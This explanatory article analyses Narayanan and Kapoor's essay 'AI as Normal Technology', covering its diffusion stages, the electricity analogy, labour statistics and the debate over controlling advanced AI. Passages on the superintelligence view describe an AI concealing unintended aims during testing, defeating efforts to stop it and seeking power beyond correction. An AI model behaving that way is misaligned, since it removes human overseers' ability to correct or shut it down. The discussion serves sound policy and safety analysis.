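# AI as Normal Technology: the argument, its conditions and the objections to it

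## The essay and what it means by "normal"

According to the normal technology view, artificial intelligence (AI) will change society much as electricity, computers and the internet did, and governments should deal with it accordingly. The name comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in mid-April 2025. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University, where Kapoor was then a doctoral candidate. They had already written a book together, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), on what AI can and cannot do, and they ran a newsletter with the same title. Both dealt with current and near-term uses of AI, whereas the essay is about its longer-term future.

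The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends freedom of speech and of the press through lawsuits, research and public education, published the essay. The Institute and Seth Lazar, a philosopher it had named senior AI adviser in August 2024, ran a project on how advanced AI might harm or strengthen democratic freedoms. The project included a private workshop in November 2024 and a public symposium on April 10 and 11, 2025. The essay suits this setting because part of its policy argument rests on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

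Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to mean three things. They describe present AI as a tool that people control. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They also recommend treating it as one, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who thinks chatbots are tools today may still expect the systems of 2035 to be something else, and someone who expects slow change may still want governments to prepare for fast change.

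Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests on rejecting technological determinism, the belief that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. They object above all to the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. In their view, people, organisations and governments decide how a society uses AI, and quite different futures remain possible. They acknowledge that they are assuming AI will follow the patterns of earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

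### From a new method to a changed society

A general-purpose technology is one that finds uses across most of the economy, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path of such a technology into four stages, which they adapt from the theory of how innovations spread. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to process and produce language. *Innovation* is the development of products that people and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision by one person, team or firm to use a product. *Diffusion* is the broader social process through which use grows. If the technology is disruptive enough, firms may have to reorganise, and norms and laws may have to change, before diffusion can be completed.

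Narayanan illustrated the sequence with programming in his slides for a World Bank conference, which are also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. The last stage, called adaptation in the slides, is "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people have software made for them individually. The stages can be decades apart. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, until their owners rebuilt them around the production line.

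Each stage has its own obstacles, which Narayanan and Kapoor call speed limits, such as safety testing and the time a firm needs to reorganise. A new model's record test scores therefore measure progress only in the first stage. Most of the essay's first part is about a separate question, how soon hospitals or law firms will work differently.

### The view the authors oppose

People who hold the superintelligence view expect AI to exceed human abilities, perhaps soon, and by so much that no earlier technology is a useful guide. They argue that intelligence gave humans their dominance over other species, and that nothing suggests human intelligence is the upper limit. Once AI systems can do AI research, they can build better successors, which do the research faster still, a process called recursive self-improvement. A system built this way might pursue aims its makers never intended, conceal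 this during testing, and then defeat any attempt to stop it. In their view, safety would depend on alignment, which means making a system act as its developer or user intends, and probably also on restricting the technology to a few organizations that governments can monitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor trace the view that AI could become superintelligent to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2023 statement by three leaders of OpenAI, so people in the industry hold it as well as the industry's critics. *AI 2027*, a scenario published two weeks before their essay, sets out a timetable for it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. The disagreement matters in practice because a measure that suits one future can do damage in the other. Restricting powerful models to a handful of companies might help to contain a superintelligence,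 but if AI is normal technology, it mainly concentrates the market and gives those companies more power.

### What the authors leave open

"AI as Normal Technology" states a worldview and does not try to answer every objection. It describes what its authors consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. They distrust numerical estimates of AI risk because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to base them on. Taken literally, a median leaves an even chance that change comes faster than the essay describes. Without a spread around that median, readers cannot tell whether the authors would find a transformation within ten years mildly surprising or close to unthinkable.

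"AI as Normal Technology" does not look beyond the world it describes in its second part, where AI is far more advanced than in 2025 and a growing share of human work consists of controlling it. The essay does not claim that progress stops there. It argues that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial society would be like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. This approach is sensible if change is gradual, and the essay rejects scenarios of sudden takeoff. If it is wrong about that, waiting for one world to arrive before thinking about the next would leave very little time.

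They also exclude military AI because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This gap matters because their own analogy suggests that rivalry could most easily override caution in military AI. When they argue that countries are unlikely to race each other into careless use of AI, they compare civilian AI with nuclear power, which did not set off an arms race, but they grant that nuclear weapons did.

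### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects, although the essay's title can suggest otherwise. The essay's second sentence compares AI to electricity, and they place their expectations for AI's impact on work at the more aggressive end of the range among economists who study it. When Chris Freeland, a librarian at the Internet Archive, introduced a talk on the essay, he summed up its idea of AI as "plain old, boring, normal". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied to such readings that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

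Narayanan and Kapoor also do not expect AI's effects to be predictable. Cars and social media changed societies in ways that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and chatbots have begun to do the same. AI companions surprised most observers, as did "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that some people develop in long exchanges with a chatbot. The manipulation of elections by AI, which many had thought imminent, had not materialised by the time they wrote. The guide also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, who in 2021 published a forecast of the world up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge the technical part eerily accurate and the part about society mostly wrong in direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. They conclude that institutions should become more adaptable and rely less on prediction. One forecaster's record is thin evidence for such a general rule.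 The rule is also awkward for them because their own estimate of "decades" is a forecast about society.

A third misunderstanding is that the view depends on AI progress stalling. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 model, released in 2025, disappointed many people who had hoped for a leap. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new sympathisers that they might not have understood the thesis. The pair expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving quickly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their view.

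Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left "a" out of the phrase "AI as normal technology". Including it would suggest that they had sorted technologies into normal and abnormal and classed AI as one particular normal technology. They mean only that people should treat everything called AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They admit that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, but they thought it would not convey what they were arguing against.

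### Whether the thesis is a tautology

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also summarise the core of their thesis. A long causal chain connects gains in AI capability to effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI rather than when a laboratory develops it. This gives individuals, organisations and governments many points to intervene, so the speed of capability gains matters less than what people do at deployment. Many of the limits on AI systems' power lie outside those systems, and should, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

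Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find this claim almost tautological, and they agree that it is very weak. They think it is worth stating because the superintelligence view contradicts it, and because two worldviews can contradict each other while each seems self-evident to the people who hold it.

The claim that AI affects the world only when somebody puts it to use is close to a definition. Very little could count against it, though it would be hard to apply the word "deployment" to a system that acted on the outside world during a test, before anyone had released it. A tautology cannot support a forecast of decades, so this claim needs to be treated separately from the other parts of the argument.

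The claim that the chain is *long* is different because events could refute it. The meaning of deployment doesn't rule out a bank or a hospital handing half of its consequential decisions to AI within a year. If many did so, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about speed. They accept this test in the essay, where they say they knew of no case of rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulatory barriers, and name the adoption rate of new applications as a key figure to track.

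The claim that the limits lie outside the AI system is the most open to objection. A better algorithm does not by itself shorten a clinical trial or reorganise a ministry. But AI might also do much of the work at the later stages, by building the product, redesigning the workflow and drafting the application to the regulator. Capability gains would then shorten the path from invention to use, and the speed of invention would matter after all. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself.

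Narayanan and Kapoor's remarks on GPT-5 make clear that they do not count a gain in capability alone as evidence against their thesis. They look instead for thresholds at which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) become capable enough to transform a given field. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates agents, and in 2025 they planned to turn it into an early warning system that would show when agents had crossed such a threshold. Crossing one would not refute the thesis, but the years afterwards would test it much harder than anything before, because non-technical barriers would then have to provide most of the limits on AI's effects.

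The essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Both predictions bear more on whether people can keep control than on how fast the economy changes. The guide adds a less specific prediction in answer to proponents of *AI 2027*, that the world in 2027 will be pretty much like 2025, but it doesn't say how to measure this.

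The thesis is harder to test because it combines a prediction with a recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that limits on AI *should* stay external, and that human choices could bring about radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. If companies gave AI systems unrestricted control over important decisions within a few years, a critic would call the prediction false, and a defender could answer that people had ignored the recommendation. Events can falsify only the prediction, so it is fairest to judge it separately from the recommendation.

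The authors think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", but this is less clear than they suggest. They also say that a reader can coherently accept their economic case and doubt their safety case, because the arguments for the two hardly overlap. Both cases share the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and both are in trouble if that premise fails. If it holds, AI might still spread slowly but be hard to control, or spread quickly but be easy to control.

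### Reception and later work

Narayanan and Kapoor called the essay the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and began expanding the argument into a book, planned for 2027. In 2025 the *New York Times* ran three opinion pieces within about a month that discussed the essay at length, including one by the columnist Ezra Klein. Klein interviewed Narayanan on October 9, 2026, and the programme notes for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) call the essay "extremely influential". The word "normal" continued to attract objections. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a California State University series on AI in education, Watters (2026) drew attention to the word's rhetorical effect.

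By then Kapoor and Narayanan had moved from commentary to building an institution. On November 10, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation. Their co-founder, Rishi Bommasani, is a senior research scholar at Stanford University and the lead author of a report on frontier AI policy for California. The founders start from four theses, none of which uses the word "normal". The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will constrain the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. The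 fourth is that protection against AI's risks needs a wide range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and that resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and adapt, is the most neglected.

The founders also place themselves on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. Technological determinists, who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks, are at the top left. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies there, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who share the premise and therefore want to slow AI's improvement. People who treat present professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them are at the bottom right. The founders put STABL at the top right, high on both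 axes.

The essay argued against one position in 2025, and the chart adds a second. The founders' example is medicine, where a determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and a defender of existing arrangements replies that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply, but they also want to work out how to make drug testing faster, for instance by running more of it in computer simulation. This fits a little awkwardly with their original prediction that institutions will hold back AI's effects. The founders now want to help institutions move faster, and the more they succeed, the sooner those effects will come.

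## Why economic change could take decades

In Part I of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that economic change could take decades, based on what slows AI at each stage. Narayanan's World Bank slides list these speed limits alongside the evidence that can show progress at each stage.

| Stage | What slows it | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models |
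| Innovation in products | Systems can do a task but not dependably | Trials in which professionals use the product |
| Early adoption | Safety, and the time people need to learn | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation of firms and society | Reorganisation, laws and norms | Economic indicators |

The stages also affect one another. Developers improve a product by seeing how people use it, so slow adoption delays improvements to the product.

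### Building products that work

Narayanan and Kapoor picture progress in computing as a ladder of generality. Each rung rests on the ones below and reduces the effort a programmer needs to make a computer do something new. Before machine learning, a programmer had to work out the logic of every task. With machine learning, the programmer can instead collect examples from which the system learns the pattern. Large language models are a higher rung. A developer can make a translation app with little work because the model already translates. One could imagine extending the ladder to artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the sense of a system that does everything out of the box, so that nobody would need to build products.

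"AI as Normal Technology" replies that climbing the ladder has made products easier to build only for some tasks. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software. AlphaZero could play as fast as its computers allowed because losing a game of chess harms no one, whereas a car that is still learning can kill someone, so its developers could expand each round of driving only cautiously.

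Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are less serious, but still serious enough to keep companies from letting AI agents learn by trial and error on real people. Narayanan and Kapoor call this obstacle the capability-reliability gap, meaning that a system may be able to do a task but still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. The gap is wider for long tasks, because each step is another chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent and it cannot correct them.

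Much of an organisation's knowledge is also tacit, meaning that staff have never written it down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. The learning loop may then have to run separately in each industry or even each firm, and privacy concerns limit how much firms share. New scientific knowledge faces a harder limit, because someone has to try a drug or an economic policy on people to find out whether it works, and societies probably will not let developers run as many of these experiments as they like.

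Another of their examples is less convincing now. They point out that social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, yet still need about a million lines of other code around them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that AI's abilities in software engineering were advancing very rapidly. Those abilities remove the sort of obstacle this example describes, a shortage of programmers' time. Software still fits the essay's distinction, because a developer can run a program against tests thousands of times and discard the failures, which makes coding more like chess than like driving. The argument therefore implies that change will be quick where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, and slow elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how much of the economy falls into each category.

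### What a bar exam measures

Test scores can make the step from model to product look shorter than it is. OpenAI's GPT-4 model reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the entrance test for American lawyers. Whether that score means anything for legal work depends on the exam's construct validity, or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the bar exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and too little to practical skills that are hard to examine in a standard format. Sorting requests by area of law is easy to score because there are clear right answers. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work is harder to score because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in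 other fields, where tasks that are easier to measure tend to be less like professional work.

Forecasts have the same problem, because forecasters need questions with unambiguous answers. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer trials in which professionals use a finished product in realistic conditions. In 2025 they read these trials as showing modest benefits, with AI helping people more often than replacing them, although copywriters and translators had already lost many jobs. But a test's low construct validity doesn't show that AI can't do the job. If the bar exam reveals little about the practice of law, a top score leaves open whether AI can work as a lawyer.

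### High-stakes decisions

Where errors can seriously harm people, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to keep diffusion slow. Their main evidence comes from a survey they both worked on, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). The survey covered 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 uses of machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision on that basis, such as whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family for child maltreatment. Narayanan and Kapoor write that most of these use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regressions based on a small set of hand-picked facts. None uses transformers, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that diffusion in these areas is decades behind innovation, largely because nobody can foresee every way a complex model might fail.

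In the survey, Wang and colleagues argue that social outcomes can't be predicted accurately, with or without machine learning. If they are right, an agency loses very little by keeping its old regression, and agencies may have passed over newer methods more because prediction is limited than because they are cautious.

The essay's main example is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large health-technology company, supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals and claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers tested the tool independently and found an AUC of 0.63. The tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was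 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. A prescription is an excellent clue in old patient records because it shows that the doctor suspected an infection, but it is useless as a warning on the ward because the doctor has already acted.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool as a penalised logistic regression. That is one of the simple methods that the essay treats as the cautious choice, rather than one of the complex models with unrestricted inputs in which Narayanan and Kapoor say such errors are hard to catch. In 2022 Epic released a more complex successor, built from decision trees, and it worked better. Across 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. False alarms remained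 common. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The tool's new version has spread slowly. In August 2025, three years after its release, 95 healthcare organisations used it, while more than 100 still used the old one. But the old, faulty version had spread widely before independent researchers exposed its failings. Dutch authorities likewise introduced an algorithm for detecting welfare fraud in 2013, and it wrongly flagged 30,000 parents. The trading halts that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as an example of a new safety limit also came after the damage, following the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. Safety requirements slow diffusion only where somebody enforces them, and in these cases they seem to have delayed sophisticated methods more than automated decisions.

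### Jobs, tasks and radiologists

Even a tool that works well may take over a task without taking over the whole job. Economists often model a job as a bundle of tasks. In this model, which Narayanan uses in his slides, AI automates some tasks while the economy creates new ones for people, an effect called reinstatement. Employment also depends on demand. Suppose AI takes over a third of the work needed for each unit a firm produces. If customers buy the same amount, the firm needs a third fewer hours of human work. If a lower price leads them to buy 50% more, the firm needs as many hours as before, since two thirds times 1.5 is 1.

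Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that once a machine does a task, the task's cost and value tend to fall sharply compared with the cost of human labour, and people turn to work that machines do not yet do, some of which may not exist today. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) similarly summarise earlier research as finding that tasks a technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while tasks that complement it gain value. If AGI means a system that can do every economically valuable task, automation keeps moving that target away by changing which tasks are valuable.

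This makes a sudden takeover of the whole economy less likely, but it assumes that people can move into new tasks before AI does. That was a fairly safe assumption for looms and spreadsheets, which each did a narrow range of things, but it is less safe for a technology that is supposed to be general. The argument also leaves open whether the new tasks will pay as well as the old ones.

Radiology is the usual test case. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* recounts that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, said "we should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. *What Large-Scale Training Data Reveals About the Future of Radiology AI*, from the UCSF Center for Intelligent Imaging, reports that imaging is growing by 3 to 4% a year and that the shortage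 is likely to get worse. At that rate the number of scans rises by 34 to 48% in a decade, so AI would have to cut radiologists' time per scan by a quarter to a third just to keep demand for their hours level.

Narayanan notes in the slides that the profession's projected growth does not seem to come from any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. Treating jobs as bundles of tasks may still explain much of the growth, and more simply, because AI products do not yet cover most of the tasks. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that the hundreds of imaging algorithms approved by the US regulator together cover only a small fraction of real imaging tasks. About 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, partly because developers need many annotated examples to train a model,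 but these conditions make up a minority of scans.

The law also protects radiologists. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that a job is reasonably secure if customers can't legally hire anyone else and whoever replaces the workers is likely to be sued. Narayanan and Kapoor count laws among their speed limits, so this supports their argument within medicine, but it also makes radiology poor evidence about unprotected work. The copywriters and translators they name as exceptions generally have no licence to protect them.

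### Forty per cent of adults, a few per cent of hours

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) estimated that AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5% of all working hours in the United States. They based this on how often and for how long people reported using generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Their August 2024 survey covered about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, of whom 39.4% used generative AI. Among people with jobs, 28% used it at work and about 11% used it every working day. On days when they used it at work, 23% of users spent under 15 minutes on it, 52% spent between 15 minutes and an hour, and 25% spent more than an hour, according to the NBER's summary of the survey, *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024).

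To convert hours of AI use into a productivity gain, they assumed that AI raises output in an assisted hour by 25%, the median result of five randomised studies. The low estimate is 0.5% × 0.25 = 0.125%, and the high estimate is 3.5% × 0.25 = 0.875%. With a 25% gain, an hour with AI produces what would otherwise take 75 minutes, so each assisted hour saves 15 minutes. Averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI, this is 12 to 84 minutes of use and 3 to 21 minutes saved per 40-hour week.

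Narayanan and Kapoor quote the productivity range without mentioning that the 25% is an assumption. Bick and colleagues warned that results from small studies may not hold for the economy as a whole. In November 2024 they asked workers how much longer the week's work would have taken without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) puts the saving at 1.4% of all working hours. It found workers about 33% more productive in each hour they used AI, which saves 20 minutes rather than the 15 implied by the 25% assumption. These figures are based on workers' own guesses, and the bank later revised its 2024 results because the order of the survey questions had changed. Workers who finish early may also take a longer break, and the time they saved would then not appear in productivity statistics. The reported saving had risen to 2.16% by early 2026, according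 to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

The survey made headlines because AI seemed to be spreading faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of people used three years after the IBM PC went on sale. At work the two were close, with 28% using AI after two years and 25% using PCs after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores the hours people spend on each technology and the price of a PC. They think AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC, depending on the measure. This is possible, but they give no figures for the hours people spent on PCs in the 1980s. It is also odd to correct for the price of a PC in a forecast, because if AI costs less to take up, that is a reason to expect it to spread faster.

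The gap between workers' and firms' adoption of AI is stronger evidence for the essay's case. A census survey found that only 5.4% of American firms had adopted AI by February 2024. Six months later, more than a quarter of workers reported using it. Many people had evidently started on their own, before their firms had reorganised anything.

### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganisation to take decades mainly because of the history of electricity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electric current, when economists were puzzled that computers were doing so little for productivity. Electricity had once been just as disappointing for productivity. Edison built his first generating stations in 1881, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American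 factories, as Tim Harford relates in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Belts and gears carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, and the engine had to run even if only one of them was in use. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts often saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and shut down one department without stopping the rest.

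*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) measures the effect by total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have been something most factories shared.

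Redesign was only part of that cause, however. Before the 1920s, scrapping a working steam-powered plant was often unprofitable. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power stations replaced generators inside individual factories. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to between 50 and 70% above their level a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge of the 1920s to electrification and the new labour market together.

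Individual factories could also gain earlier than the national figures suggest. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, collected reports on North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and tracked 714 cotton mills over time. Factories that electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those that didn't. In many cases the obstacle was getting electricity. Mills that had invested in water power switched less often than steam-powered ones. Factories belonging to corporations switched more often than those belonging to partnerships or individuals, which probably found it harder to raise money. Being near a hydroelectric plant helped, but only within about 30 kilometres. These patterns show that owners had reasons to wait besides not knowing how to use electric power. Damron's data begin more than twenty years after Edison's first stations, however, so they can't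 show that the earliest adopters gained much.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Some of these delays have no close counterpart in AI. A mill owner in the countryside might have to wait for a power line and a loan, whereas a law firm already has the computers and internet connection it needs to use a language model. The need to reorganise is a closer parallel. Harford cites research by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, who found that many companies had invested in computers for little reward, while those willing to reorganise had benefited greatly.

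The forty-year figure comes from the United States, a pioneer of electrification, and later adopters can move faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a latecomer can adopt a developed technology without repeating every mistake. Similarly, once one firm finds a good way to work with AI, its competitors may be able to copy the method or buy it as software, though tacit knowledge limits how much they can copy.

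It is also unclear which year to count from. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would end in 2062, while forty years from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 ended in 1996. AI could also be a late phase of the computer's own diffusion, in which case much of the groundwork, such as networks and digital records, is already in place. The expected pace also depends on the choice of precedent. In data from Bick and colleagues, internet use in the United States rose from 20% in the second year after its commercial opening to 60% in the seventh. Use is not the same as transformation, but the internet would be a precedent for faster change than the dynamo.

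David and Wright warned against this kind of forecasting. They thought the history of the dynamo showed that it was too early to be disappointed by computers. But they said it could not be used to predict the pace or shape of future change, which depended on private and public decisions that nobody had yet made.

The most important difference is that an electric motor could not help to redesign the factory, whereas AI may do some of the reorganising itself. How long the change takes therefore depends on how much of the delay AI can remove. The history of electricity gives good reason to doubt that an economy will change overnight, but much weaker evidence on whether the change will take one decade or four. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan attached an explicit condition to the whole framework, calling it correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement,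 makes AI's future impacts very different from its past ones.

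## Why people could stay in control of advanced AI

Slow economic change would give people time to prepare for very capable AI, but it would not by itself keep that AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument that people could stay in control in Parts II and III of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that people can control AI without first aligning it and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", though they have since become more cautious.

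### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than capability, which is only what a system can do. A program that can write perfect payment instructions has a capability, but it gains power over money when somebody connects it to a bank account or when it gets access on its own. People who expect superintelligence often picture animals and humans along a line in order of intelligence, with plenty of room for AI beyond the human end. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that this line ranks intelligence instead of power. They also object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone to measure them on a single scale.

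Narayanan and Kapoor argue from human history that biology does not fix the limits of human ability. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools and technology. By the standards of those ancestors, modern humans are already "superintelligent". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI, as the latest tool, will extend human ability further.

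This comparison shows that tools matter a great deal, but it cannot show that brains matter little, because the people it compares have nearly the same brains. Chimpanzees have long had human tools within reach and have built nothing like a civilisation with them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, raises the question of how humans developed technology if not through intelligence. An AI system that could invent and use its own tools might gain power in the same way.

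The change of vocabulary still helps by narrowing the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they disagree with the superintelligence view about the consequences.

### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, gives a typical definition. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, describe it as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such comparisons go wrong because they leave out what people can do with AI. They do not set out their argument step by step, but one can reconstruct it like this:

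1. Human ability includes the tools people use, and even other intelligences that people put to work.
2. AI is one of these tools, so whatever AI can do adds to what people can do.
3. The right comparison is therefore between AI acting alone and people acting with AI.
4. People with AI do at least as well as AI alone, except perhaps where a task demands more speed than humans have.
5. Few important tasks demand such speed. For those that do, people can build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the whole, as they do in nuclear reactors.
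6. So it makes little sense to call AI more intelligent than people who have its help, and the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. AI's abilities add to people's abilities only as long as AI does what people want. A system that works against its users doesn't add to their abilities, just as a mutinous army doesn't add to the strength of the government it is overthrowing. A critic can therefore repair the definition of superintelligence by making it a system that could outdo all of humanity together with every AI system that still obeys people. This definition is coherent, even though such a system may be impossible.

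This makes the argument circular when Narayanan and Kapoor use it to support their case for control. They argue that control is much more tractable if AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people with AI's help. But people can count on that help only if they control AI. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that the claim about capability is true "by construction", because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in "human + AI".

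Premise 4 can also hold when people have little control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it. The team then plays as well as the program, which satisfies the premise, but the human contributes nothing. Similarly, a manager who accepted all of an AI system's recommendations because they could hardly improve on them would have a powerful tool but very little control.

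"AI as Normal Technology" makes a second argument for readers who define superintelligence by performance. Chance limits how well anyone can do many real tasks, and its authors think trained people are already close to that limit in some of them, including forecasting and persuasion. They conclude that superintelligence in this sense is impossible, or at least much less impressive than people imagine. Bensinger and colleagues expect the opposite, because once computers could do a task at all, they have usually gone on to do it far better than people. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best. Evidence can settle this disagreement, unlike the argument about coherence.

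### The two arrows

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control as an argument with two steps, in which increasing capability leads to increasing power, and that power leads to loss of control. They do not expect capability to stop increasing, so they see only two ways to prevent loss of control. Society can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or it can make sure that powerful systems do not act against people.

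People who hold the superintelligence view have little hope of controlling a superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into causal chains, describes their reasoning. A vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so people could neither control it nor bargain with it. It would also have a reason to seek power, because resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. Safety would therefore depend on alignment, which would have to work the first time. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), this school generally holds that if anyone activates a superintelligence before solving alignment, nobody will ever be able to regain control of it or change its goals.

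Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, would rather prevent systems from gaining that much power than rely on a system that already has it to behave well. If they succeed, alignment can be imperfect without causing a catastrophe. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* recounts a May 2025 debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and traces the central disagreement to this diagram.

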